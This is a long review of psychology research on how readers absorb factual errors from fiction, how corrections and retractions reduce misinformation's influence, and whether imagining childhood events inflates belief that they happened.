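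Forgetting the source may affect specific answers and general attitudes differently. A person has to recall the name to write "the Atlantic" on a quiz, and that gets harder with time. But they need only a vague sense of having come across the idea to agree a little more that mental illness is contagious. A sleeper effect is therefore more plausible for broad claims, though neither experiment directly compared them with specific answers.

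### Three ways to keep fact and fiction apart

Gander and colleagues argue that source monitoring cannot be the only way people separate fact from fiction in memory. Most people know that unicorns are fictional but couldn't say where they learned about them. Remembering the source also isn't enough when that source mixes fact and fiction, as most novels do. They propose three mechanisms for separating the two, each of which can fail differently.

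| Mechanism | How it identifies fiction | When it fails | When distraction should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about content | The content conflicts with what the person knows about the world | The content is realistic | While remembering |
| Source monitoring | The person recalls the source and knows that it is fictional | The person forgets or mistakes the source, or the source also contains facts | While first learning, and also while remembering if the person has to think about it |
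| Associative link | The memory is directly connected with the concept of fiction | The link is weak or never formed | While first learning |

Reasoning about content is slow and conscious. It lets people conclude that an event involving dragons never happened, even if they can't remember which book it came from. Source monitoring can be automatic or deliberate, as when someone remembers reading a particular novel in a particular armchair. The associative link explains how people know something is fictional when they can't tell from its content or source. Adults know that Santa Claus is fictional without remembering who told them or reasoning that a man who looks like him couldn't exist. According to Gander and colleagues, adults' memory of him is connected with the idea of fiction. The mind forms such links automatically when a person learns something and believes it is fictional. Without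 a link, the mind treats the information as fact by default.

The remark about the Atlantic could get past all three. It is plausible to anyone who doesn't know which ocean is largest. Readers can remember that it came from a story and still believe it, because the same story contains true statements about the world. And because the sentence concerns a real ocean, they have no particular reason to connect it with fiction as they read. Marsh and colleagues found that readers knew they were using the stories, which counts against forgetting the source as the main cause of the immediate errors. Readers may instead have failed to connect the sentence with fiction, or they may have decided on reflection that realistic stories usually get their geography right.

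Even if nothing connected the claim with fiction, that would not explain why people believe they knew it before the experiment. This illusion of prior knowledge is a mistake about the claim's source, and ease of recall seems to be the best explanation for it.

In the experiments by Fazio and colleagues, people failed to reason about the content of what they read. Those who knew who invented the light bulb could have rejected a story that credited Franklin, but knowing a fact is evidently not enough if nothing prompts a person to use it.

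Forgetting the source fits the delayed results better. Barber and colleagues found that answers shifted from "remembered" to "just known", as one would expect if people were losing the memory of the reading. If the growth in Appel and Richter's result is real, it could have the same cause, but it could also come from associative links that weakened over the two weeks. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the story had already influenced its readers on the first day, before they had much time to forget anything.

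The associative link is hard to test with results like these because it can explain almost any of them afterwards. If a reader believes a fictional claim, the link was weak, and if the reader doesn't, it was strong. The proposal is more useful for predicting the effects of distraction. Suppose people keep a string of digits in mind while reading a story. If they rely on associative links, they should later mistake more of its fiction for fact, but keeping the digits in mind only during the test should have little effect. If they rely on reasoning about content, keeping the digits in mind during the test should lead to more of these mistakes, and doing so only while reading should have little effect.

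Gander and colleagues also suggest teaching people new facts and fictions from several sources, then testing whether they remember each item's source and whether it was fictional. They predict that remembering one will be unrelated to remembering the other. For the test to be fair, every source would have to mix fact and fiction. If one book contained only fiction, anyone who remembered reading an item there could infer that it was fictional, whether or not they had formed a link.

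## What makes readers more or less likely to absorb a story's errors?

Readers absorb fewer of a story's errors if they check its claims one at a time as they read. This is the best-supported finding, though few people would want to read a novel that way. There is also good evidence that plausible errors mislead more people than implausible ones. The evidence is weaker for the effect of fantasy settings, and mixed or sparse for the effects of readers' absorption in the story, their age, and labels that call the story fiction.

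### Warnings and extra time

Warnings made no difference in the first experiment of *Learning errors from fiction*, perhaps because the students were too busy following the text to look for errors. To test this, the researchers warned every student in a second experiment and gave them stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. The easier stories should have left more attention for checking, but their readers were no less likely to absorb the errors.

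The people Fazio and colleagues misled about the light bulb also knew in advance that the stories would contain errors, as The Conversation's *Writing's power to deceive* points out.

Two other measures backfired. People repeated more of a story's errors when it was presented more slowly, although this should have given them time to compare it with what they knew. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, pointed readers to the particular statements that might be wrong. According to Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, this can make people use the errors even more than usual. People apparently used the extra time and attention to learn the sentences instead of checking them.

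These failures are surprising because similar measures help people who witness an event and then read a misleading account of it. In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, people told to read such an account slowly were better at resisting its false details. Warnings also help witnesses. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites a meta-analysis in which warnings that identified the misleading details worked better than general ones.

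The difference probably arises because witnesses know which memory to compare the account with. Someone reading a story would have to consult everything they know about oceans, light bulbs and medicine, and the story gives them no particular reason to.

A warning that reduces errors may only have made people more cautious. Salovich (2022), in *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information*, cites experiments in which warnings reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. The leakage rate counts only false answers, so such a warning would appear to work even though readers had become no better at telling true claims from false ones.

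### Checking claims one at a time

In the third experiment of *Learning errors from fiction*, students had to press a key whenever they detected an error. They later repeated fewer of the story's errors, but still repeated some. Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that 5% of the errors students acknowledged while reading still appeared in their answers.

Rapp and colleagues called this improvement modest and tested whether correcting the errors would do more. They adapted "The Kidnapping", the story that Appel and Richter used, to include 16 claims in true or false versions. One false version was that brushing your teeth leads to gum disease. In a preliminary survey, students chose the true version of these claims about 92% of the time, so the story's errors mostly contradicted what students already knew.

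In the first experiment, 28 students read the story and then judged whether related statements were true in everyday life. They were wrong 29.4% of the time when the story contained a false claim on the subject and 14.5% when it contained a true one. Another 28 students read a detective story that didn't mention these subjects, and they were also wrong 14.5% of the time. So the false claims roughly doubled the error rate, while the true ones had no measurable effect, presumably because most students already knew them.

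The best test of checking for errors was a later experiment with 96 students. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the story normally, correct anything inaccurate, or just highlight it. They also removed the characters' reasons for their claims, which probably explains why mistakes were less common overall.

| What students did while reading | Wrong judgments after a true claim | Wrong judgments after a false claim |
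|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| Corrected errors | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Highlighted errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |

False claims again doubled the number of mistakes ordinary readers made, but they made no reliable difference to students who corrected or highlighted errors. Students who corrected the story spent about 24 minutes on it, compared with 20 for ordinary readers, but the benefit remained after the researchers accounted for the extra time.

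Students in the two checking groups marked about five of the eight false claims on average. Those who corrected the story went on to misjudge 4.0% of the claims they had marked and 26.8% of those they had missed. For those who highlighted, the figures were 2.4% and 22.6%.

These gaps exaggerate how much the marking itself helped. A student who is sure that seat belts save lives is more likely to mark a claim that they don't, and also more likely to answer correctly later, whether or not they marked it. But if marking had only shown which claims students already knew about, the checking groups would have made as many mistakes overall as ordinary readers. After false claims, students who corrected errors made fewer than half as many mistakes as ordinary readers, and those who highlighted errors made about two-thirds as many.

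The effect may have been larger than in the key-pressing experiment because nearly everyone could have recognised these claims as false. The quiz experiments also included obscure facts, which few readers could check from memory.

*The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) lists four papers, including the two described here, in which people absorbed less misinformation when they checked for accuracy. Another of the four, by Brashier and colleagues, studied the illusory truth effect of repeated statements. According to Salovich, judging statements for accuracy on first reading removed the effect, but only for falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts.

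Salovich tested whether checking statements for accuracy helps people give the right answer or only avoid the wrong one. In the first of seven experiments, 171 people recruited online read 81 statements, some true and some false, such as "The largest planet in the solar system is Saturn". They all knew from the instructions that some were false. One group rated each statement for accuracy, and the other rated how interesting it was. Both groups then answered general-knowledge questions in their own words. The accuracy group repeated fewer of the false answers and gave more right ones, so they weren't just leaving more questions blank.

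In two further experiments, people benefited even when Salovich asked for accuracy ratings only intermittently. When the statements took the form of tweets, people who judged their accuracy also repeated fewer errors than people who rated how interesting the tweets were or how likely they would be to "like" them.

### Getting people to check without asking them

Salovich and David Rapp had earlier found that people overestimate their ability to detect inaccurate statements in a story, and that those who are worst at it overestimate the most. Such people have little reason to start checking for errors on their own, so Salovich tried telling people how susceptible they were to false statements.

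Both positive and negative feedback reduced errors and increased correct answers. Telling people that their use of false information was being monitored had similar benefits. Since even positive feedback helped, feedback probably worked by making people think about accuracy rather than by lowering their self-confidence.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for explicit checking. The participants read separate statements, not stories, and nobody monitors people who read novels at home. Salovich also notes that in other research, brief tasks meant to get people thinking about accuracy sometimes had small effects that were hard to replicate.

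### Plausible errors and prior knowledge

*Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021) describes experiments by Hinze and colleagues that compared plausible and implausible errors in stories. One plausible error was that Lee Oswald assassinated President Lincoln, and an implausible one was that Andrew Johnson did. Readers accepted the plausible errors almost as readily as the truth, but the implausible ones were less likely to mislead them.

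Oswald did assassinate a president, so his name fits the question well enough to pass a quick check. Marsh and Yang (2017) likewise say that people may check only superficially and miss errors that are "close enough". The Moses illusion is the standard example.

Houts also tested whether blatant mistakes early in a story would make readers doubt what came later. Each story contained three claims. The first two were either both true or both absurd (the *Titanic* was the Pilgrims' first boat). The last was true, slightly wrong (the Atlantic is the largest ocean) or absurd (the Red Sea is the largest ocean).

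The absurd claims at the start made a clear difference only when the last claim was true, in which case readers answered the question about it correctly less often. To be a useful precaution, distrust should do the opposite and protect people from falsehoods without stopping them from learning truths. However, the experiment was for a master's thesis and needs replicating.

In the quiz experiments, knowing the right answer did surprisingly little to protect readers from a story's errors. Psychologists who study repeated statements disagree about why. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the correct facts. Its model of their answers suggested that people sometimes judge a statement by how easily it comes to mind, even when they know enough to tell whether it is true.

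*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared that model with one in which knowledge takes precedence. The two models fitted existing data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 people strongly favoured the second. If that is right, people may make these errors more because they often fail to recall what they know than because they ignore it.

Readers' opinions can also interfere with how they check claims. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) asked people to judge claims about controversial scientific questions, such as whether biofuels are good for the environment. People made more mistakes about false claims that agreed with their existing beliefs.

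Abendroth and Richter then looked for the same bias in a task that didn't ask people to judge whether claims were true. Instead, people read a statement word by word and decide whether its last word is spelled correctly. They tend to answer "yes" more slowly when the statement conflicts with what they know, which suggests that they check it automatically. False claims slowed people down when the claims contradicted their beliefs, but not reliably when the claims agreed with them. Both results held in a further experiment with 226 people that took prior knowledge into account. A novel's false claim about biofuels would probably also get past sympathetic readers more easily, though these experiments used single claims, not stories.

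### Unrealistic stories

Horton, Rapp and colleagues (*Amazing Stories*, 2014) put correct, false or neutral information into realistic and unrealistic stories. In two experiments, people who then took a general-knowledge test used the false information less if it came from an unrealistic story. An undergraduate thesis, *Witches, Warlocks, and...Fulgurites?* (Vaisarova, 2014), also suggests that fantasy partly protects readers. It found signs that people consider a story's genre after remembering something from it, when deciding whether to use it.

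Since the realistic stories were fiction too, readers' knowledge that they were reading fiction can't explain the difference. Perhaps witches and dragons keep reminding readers that the author is making things up. These reminders might strengthen the associative link that Gander and colleagues propose.

The extra caution is not very selective. Under Friend's Reality Assumption, a dragon in a story is no reason to doubt the story's geography. A reader who distrusts every fact in a fantasy novel will avoid its errors, but will also learn less from an author who was careful with the details.

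### Absorption in the story

Psychologists use the term "transportation" for absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, imagery and feelings are focused on its events. A transported reader may have little attention left for noticing errors. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) found that readers who were more transported noticed fewer false notes in a story and agreed more with the beliefs it implied.

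For factual errors, the evidence mostly points the other way. Rapp and colleagues found no correlation between transportation and readers' performance, but only 28 people read the misleading story, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

A better test is to compare a story with something less absorbing. In two experiments, *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015) put misleading statements either in a story or in a list of sentences that resembled the story in several other ways. People rated the story as more engaging but picked up more errors from the list.

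The researchers think a story encourages people to focus on how its events fit together, so they are less likely to remember a stray detail about an ocean. To test this, they had some people also fill in missing letters, which makes readers concentrate on individual items. The task made people pick up more errors from the story but made no difference to the list. How people process a text therefore seems to matter more for this kind of error than how much it engages them.

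The two sets of results may be compatible. Green and Brock studied beliefs that followed from the events of the story, which an absorbed reader is likely to think about. The size of an ocean usually has nothing to do with the plot, and a reader caught up in the voyage may not take it in.

### Fiction labels

Strange and Leung (1999) presented the same story as either news or fiction, a comparison the narrator experiments did not make. The story was about a student close to dropping out of high school, and under both labels it influenced what readers thought about the causes of dropping out. Green and Brock likewise found that calling a story fact or fiction generally made little difference to its effect on beliefs.

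These results concern opinions about social questions, where a made-up example can be as thought-provoking as a real one. A reader could reasonably learn something from a realistic story about why students drop out, but a fictional character's claim is a poor reason to change one's mind about which ocean is the largest. The experiments therefore show that labeling a story as fiction can have little effect on how much it persuades people, but they don't show that the label would be just as ineffective at stopping people from learning specific false facts.

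### Older readers

Older people have accumulated more knowledge, which could help them resist a story's errors, but they are worse at remembering sources, which could make them absorb more. In 2005, Marsh and colleagues gave stories to healthy younger and older adults and to people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. True statements of fairly well-known facts helped all the groups answer questions later. False statements misled the healthy older adults, so age doesn't make people immune.

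Older adults may make better use of what they know. In two experiments, repeating a false statement made younger adults more likely to believe it even when they had the relevant knowledge, but affected older adults only when they lacked it. It is unclear whether this advantage extends to stories.

Memory loss could also make people less likely to repeat a story's errors on a quiz, since they can repeat only the errors they remember. If people with dementia repeated few errors, that would therefore not show that they were better at separating fact from fiction.

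### Why noticing an error helps more than knowing the story is fiction

Readers who doubted everything in a story because it was labeled fiction would lose the accurate background along with the errors. Someone who notices that one claim is false can reject it and still learn from the rest.

Noticing an error also changes what a person remembers. Rapp and colleagues suggest that readers may store a correction along with the false claim, or that recalling the right answer while reading may make it easier to recall again. A reader who thinks "No, it's the Pacific" at the remark about the Atlantic is likely to remember both the remark and the objection when later quizzed on the largest ocean. Someone who knew only that the story was fiction would have no objection to remember, so "the Atlantic" could easily come to mind before what they learned at school.

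Timing matters. As described earlier, recalling the right answers before reading did not protect people from a story's errors. Rapp and colleagues point out that such tasks still let people take in a false claim when they reach it, because nothing requires them to compare it with what they know. Coloured type has a similar weakness, since it draws attention to a claim without making readers evaluate it.

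It is less certain that people have to think of the right answer to benefit from judging accuracy. Salovich discusses experiments by Weil and Mudrik in which bringing the relevant knowledge to mind just beforehand did not help people deal with false statements. A reader may tell that macadamias aren't berries because the two don't seem to belong together. They might then remember only that the claim was wrong, which would be enough to stop them from repeating it but not to give the right answer. Salovich's participants did give more right answers after judging accuracy, so at least some of them probably thought of the truth.

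General suspicion seems to help much less than catching specific errors. In both experiments where Rapp and colleagues asked students to check the story, those who missed an error later misjudged it about as often as people who had read the story normally. The missed errors were probably the ones students knew least about, so this comparison could hide a small benefit from suspicion. But students looking for mistakes had more reason to be suspicious than someone who merely knows that a book is a novel, and their suspicion didn't measurably protect them from the errors they missed.

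Readers usually need to know the correct fact to notice an error. If they don't know which ocean is the largest, they can't tell that "the Atlantic" is wrong, however carefully they read, unless they look it up.

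## Does correcting a false claim remove its influence?

A reader who doesn't know which ocean is the largest can't spot a story's mistake about it, but someone else can correct it afterwards. Corrections usually help, but they often remove only part of a false claim's influence, and the benefit tends to fade. Even people who can repeat a correction sometimes keep reasoning as if the claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

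### The warehouse fire

Much of the research uses a version of an experiment that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted it for 64 students at the University of Michigan. Each student read a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, printed one to a page, and could not turn back to earlier pages.

The fifth message described a storage closet. Students in the two correction groups read that it had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message from a police investigator corrected this, saying the closet had been empty before the fire. The "immediate" group read the correction on the next page, and the "delayed" group read it as message 12. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

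The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked about facts in the messages. Ten more required inferences, for example about what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Two final questions checked whether the students had noticed a correction.

A coder counted the inferences that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas, without knowing which group each student was in. An answer counted if it mentioned the paint or cylinders, blamed carelessness, or referred to the closet without indicating that it was empty. The control group averaged 1.3 such inferences, since anyone can guess that somebody was careless. The delayed group averaged 3.5 and the immediate group 4.0. If each answer counted only once, the corrected groups were 22 (delayed) and 27 (immediate) percentage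 points above the control group, not far below the leakage rate of 32 points in the first narrator experiment.

Almost all the students had noticed the correction. Everyone in the delayed group and 91% of the immediate group mentioned it accurately in one of the memory tests, and excluding the others did not change the pattern of results. The students' inferences were also much the same whether the correction explicitly denied that there had been any paint or gas or mentioned them only in passing.

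The immediate group had almost no time to draw conclusions from the claim before it was corrected, and only learned afterwards about the features of the fire that paint and gas might explain. Their result ruled out a popular explanation among psychologists, that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and then fail to go back and correct them all. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, again found that an immediate correction worked no better than a later one. People must therefore be able to draw new conclusions from a claim after they have learned that it is false.

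### How much does a retraction remove?

The 1992 experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction, so it couldn't show how much the correction helped. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added one. Students averaged 3.88 inferences from the paint and gas when no correction followed and 3.40 when one did. Students who read that the closet was empty, and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, averaged 1.13.

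These three numbers give what the story experiments could not, a measure of how much a frame weakens a claim that people would otherwise have taken as true. The share of a plain assertion's effect that disappears when a frame marks the claim as false, fictional or doubtful is the frame reduction:

frame reduction = (effect of plain assertion − effect of framed claim) ÷ effect of plain assertion

The uncorrected claim added 2.75 inferences to the baseline and the retracted claim added 2.27, about 17% fewer. With only 61 students in three groups, this small difference could be due to chance.

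A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a correction works better if it also offers another cause. Some students learned that the closet was empty and then that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never retracted | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
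| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

With the last group as the baseline, the retraction alone removed about 8% of the claim's effect, while the retraction with signs of arson removed about 77%. The 8% may be slightly too low, because students who have arson as an explanation probably think less about negligence than students with no explanation.

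Students who knew about the arson had mostly stopped using the paint and gas to explain the fire. But as the last column shows, they still mentioned these materials, without noting that the police had ruled them out, nearly as often as students who had never read a correction.

How much influence researchers find also depends on how they ask. In the 61-student experiment, about 65% of students referred to the paint and gas at least once as if they had been there, but only 13% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Many others blamed faulty wiring, but they could still have thought that the paint fed the flames. Asking only about the cause would have missed most of the claim's influence.

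### Why do people go on using a retracted claim?

Johnson and Seifert propose that people try to understand an event as a chain of causes. Paint and gas beside a short circuit explain the fumes, the explosions and the intensity of the fire. A bare retraction removes that explanation without offering another cause, so people fall back on the retracted claim to keep the story coherent. This is the causal-gap account, and other researchers call versions of it the mental-model or model-updating account.

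*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the retrieval account, in which memories of a claim and of its correction compete, and the claim has its effect when it comes to mind and the correction doesn't. Someone asked about explosions may think of gas cylinders and write that down before remembering what the investigator reported. They could still recall the correction if asked about it, as Johnson and Seifert's students did.

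The accounts make different predictions. If the problem is a causal gap, a retraction should work less well when the claim explained something important, and giving people a new cause should help even those who remember the retraction poorly. If the problem is retrieval, anything that makes the correction easier to remember should help, and the claim's influence should return as memory of the correction fades, whether or not the claim explained anything.

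The arson result favours the causal-gap account. Students who read about the arson drew far fewer inferences from the paint and gas than those who read the retraction alone, even though fewer of them recalled the correction (75% compared with 95%). The retrieval account could also explain this result if the arson gave students something else to think of when asked about the explosions, so that the gas cylinders came to mind less often.

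Johnson and Seifert also pointed to the students who read about the shop across the street, 80% of whom remembered what it sold but rarely used it to explain the fire. This is good evidence against the idea that any mention of paint is enough to make people blame it for the fire. The evidence against the retrieval account is weaker, because paint in another building is a poor explanation for a fire even if it comes to mind quickly.

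*Did he or didn't he?* notes that studies disagree about whether retracted accusations continue to affect what people think of someone. One explanation is that participants often read a list of unrelated things the person did. The accusation doesn't explain any of the others, so retracting it leaves no gap in the reader's understanding of them. More recently, *The continued influence effect and situation models* reported further evidence for the model-updating account.

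Some of the students may have had good reason to doubt the retraction, though both accounts treat their answers as mistakes. They read that a closet contained paint and gas, then that it had been empty, but they also read about toxic fumes and explosions, which make the original report more likely to be right. If a student concluded that the investigator was wrong, their answer isn't an example of leakage, because they didn't think the claim was false. Signs of arson would remove much of the reason for doubt, which may partly explain why they helped so much.

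### Average effects

Later researchers have generally found smaller effects than Johnson and Seifert did. In one of their 1994 experiments, students who had read the retracted claim referred to it more often than the control group did, by 1.52 standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated that experiment online with 44 French speakers and found a difference of 0.69 standard deviations.

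Their participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the claim and its retraction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving the paint and gas, while the control group gave 15.8, about what an even split would produce. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29 standard deviations.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss an attempted replication by Connor Desai and Reimers that found no difference between the groups. But the control group in that study read a correction stating that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. The correction exposed them to the claim, so their answers can't show how people would have responded without seeing it.

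Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not quite eliminate the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview or came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when the correction was delayed. The source effects suggest that continued influence depends partly on whom people trust, as well as on causal gaps and memory.

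Such a small average does not show that corrections nearly always succeed. In another meta-analysis, *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief. Real-world misinformation was harder to correct than claims that researchers had made up, and misinformation about politics and marketing was harder to correct than misinformation about health.

These averages depend heavily on which measures researchers combine. The abstract of a 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin described attempts to debunk scientific misinformation as unsuccessful on average. The effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that this figure mixed two opposite measures. It counted how far a correction reduced belief as positive and how much false belief remained afterward as negative. Simmons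 compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they had hoped to lose but didn't, and concluding that the diet had no effect.

When Simmons separated the measures, corrections reduced false belief by 0.48 standard deviations but left it 0.39 higher than it would have been without the misinformation. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection to the original analysis in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

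In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered that they had never suggested that corrections do nothing, and estimated the effect of correction alone at 0.39. They had combined the measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They also wanted to know whether corrections outweighed the misinformation, with zero meaning that neither outweighed the other. But zero on this scale is a considerable success, because it means that the correction removed about half of the misinformation's effect.

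Chan and Albarracin also found signs that researchers leave some results unpublished. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing, as did studies in which little false belief persisted. Pooling the two sets made the gaps less visible but couldn't restore the missing studies, so the separate averages may both be too high. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because the underlying studies differ so much. Corrections of scientific claims probably reduce belief but usually leave some of it behind, and any more exact figure is unreliable.

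Stating the facts before the false claim doesn't seem to make a correction more effective. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the facts both before and after the false claim. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared this with a correction that stated the false claim and then the facts. Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich worked no better than the other.

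### Warnings before a retraction

General warnings did not help readers of stories with errors, but warnings can make retractions more effective. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, told some people in detail about the continued influence effect before the experiment began. These people relied less on the retracted claim, but still used it to some extent. A more general warning that facts are not always properly checked had less effect. Warnings probably help here, as they do with witnesses, because people know which claim to distrust.

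*Vaccination against misinformation* reports that inoculation also reduces the continued influence of false claims. Inoculation teaches people beforehand how misleading messages work, often by showing them a weak example and a rebuttal. Walter and Murphy found that rebutting a claim was generally more effective than warning people in advance.

### Forgotten "false" tags and the backfire effect

A person who reads that a claim is false may later remember the claim but forget that it was false. This resembles the sleeper effect, except that people forget a statement about the claim itself rather than a reason to distrust its source. In 2005, Skurnik and colleagues reported that repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false helped them at first, but made them more likely to remember it as true a few days later.

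Correcting a false claim may eventually strengthen belief in it if the correction repeats the claim. Repetition makes the claim more familiar, and familiar claims tend to seem true. The "false" label outweighs this familiarity while people remember it, but once they forget it, they may believe the claim more than if nobody had corrected it. Psychologists call this proposed effect the familiarity backfire effect, and for a time it led to advice against repeating a myth when debunking it.

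That advice now looks mistaken. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* cites several studies that failed to replicate the familiarity backfire effect. As its title suggests, reminding people of the false claim during a correction can improve their memory for the correction, perhaps because the reminder shows them which belief to change.

Evidence for other kinds of backfire is also weak. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, note that recent studies have failed to find the effect even under conditions that should favour it. Unreliable measurement may explain some of the earlier reports. In *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues link apparent backfire to questions that measure belief inconsistently. Suppose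 a person's belief in a claim is really about 5 out of 10, but their ratings vary between 3 and 7. By chance, they might give a 4 before a correction and a 6 after it. A researcher who looks only for increases would find some like this even if the correction caused none of them.

In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) found that people update their beliefs very well immediately after a correction but seldom keep the whole improvement. People who forget the correction are more likely to slip back toward their original belief.

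*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments that followed 6,983 participants over time. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effect had largely disappeared within two weeks. Part of that decline could have occurred because people who hadn't seen a fact-check gradually forgot the false claim, which would also narrow the gap between the two groups. But "accuracy reminders", which brought the correction back to mind, made its effect last significantly longer. This suggests that the effect faded at least partly because people had stopped thinking of the correction, and not only because of the false claim's place in a causal account.

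People who forget that a claim was labelled false therefore seem to believe it about as much as they did before the correction, and usually not more. The causal-gap account may better explain why the claim still influences people minutes after a retraction, when nearly everyone remembers the retraction, while the retrieval account may better explain its influence weeks later.

### Retracted claims and fictional ones

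*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes continued influence as an effect of information that people first receive as true and later learn is false. But readers of a novel usually know from the start that nobody is asserting its events as true. A fiction label should therefore have an advantage over a retraction, because readers can apply it as they read, before they build beliefs on the content. A retraction is more specific, however. The police investigator withdrew one claim about one closet, while a fiction label covers a novel's accurate sentences along with its errors.

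The warehouse experiments complicate the comparison because the fire was invented. A student who wrote that gas cylinders caused the explosions may have been describing their understanding of the booklet rather than a belief about a real building. But *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that researchers have also found the effect for false beliefs about education.

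The causal-gap account applies to only some of a story's content. A character's remark about the Atlantic explains nothing else in the plot, so a reader can reject it and still follow the story. On this account, the remark should be easier to correct than the claim about the paint and gas. The retrieval account predicts that the correction will work when the reader thinks of it, and that "the Atlantic" may come to mind again when they don't.

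A correction to a general-knowledge error can also supply the replacement that a bare retraction lacks. "It's the Pacific" gives the reader another answer, much as the petrol-soaked rags gave the students another cause for the fire, while "It isn't the Atlantic" leaves the question open. This may partly explain why correcting a story's errors while reading worked so well in the experiments by Rapp and colleagues.

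## Can imagining an event make people believe it happened?

Imagining a childhood event can make people slightly more confident that it happened, but it seldom convinces them. They are much more likely to report a detailed false memory when a researcher also claims that a parent remembers the event. Psychologists often discuss both results as false memory, which can make imagination alone look more powerful than it is.

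### Rating, imagining and rating again

*Imagination inflation* (Garry, Manning and Loftus, 1996) gave the effect its name. The researchers asked 38 college students how likely it was that various childhood events, such as breaking a window with a hand, had happened to them. The students rated each event from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). Two weeks later they imagined some of the events and then rated all of them again.

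The main analysis covered events that students had first rated between 1 and 4, because the researchers wanted to study the effect of imagining events that probably never happened. Ratings rose for 34% of the events students had imagined and 25% of those they had not.

This difference isn't comparable to the leakage rates in the quiz experiments, because a move from 1 to 2 counts as a rise even though the student still thinks the event almost certainly didn't happen. Most ratings did not rise. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, note that ratings rose to 8, the top of the scale, for six of the 112 imagined events and two of the 119 events that students had not imagined.

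Their review covers 19 data sets from such experiments. Seventeen included a valid test of whether imagining raised people's average belief, and 11 of those found a reliable effect. Fourteen reported average ratings before and after imagining. In 13 of these, imagining added at most one point on the scale, and the average stayed in the lower half, nearer to "did not happen". Some psychologists therefore describe imagination inflation as a loss of disbelief, which seems fair for the typical result.

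### Would the ratings have risen anyway?

Low ratings tend to rise on a second test even if nothing happens in between. Suppose a student's rating of how likely it is that an event happened averages 3, but on any given day they might circle anything from 1 to 5. A researcher who studies only ratings from 1 to 4 will include this student if they circled 1 and exclude them if they circled 5. The remaining ratings are too low on average, so they will rise on the next test. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make it look as if imagining the event increased belief in it, much as unreliable ratings can make a correction appear to backfire.

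In 2001, Pezdek and Eddy argued that regression toward the mean explained the whole effect. They repeated the experiment with 43 students and 32 older adults. As regression predicts, ratings rose for events first rated unlikely and fell for events first rated likely, whether or not participants had imagined the events.

Defenders of the effect replied that the experiment already allows for regression, because regression also affects the events that people don't imagine. Only the difference between the two sets of events counts as inflation. In Pezdek and Eddy's own data, ratings rose for 39% of the unlikely events that people imagined and 25% of those they didn't. The average increases were 1.13 points for the imagined events and 0.68 points for the others.

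That 0.45-point difference was not statistically reliable, so Pezdek and Eddy's result could still be due to chance. But if imagining an event affects only a minority of people, everyone whose rating stays the same brings the average change closer to zero. An experiment with 75 people could easily miss an effect that small.

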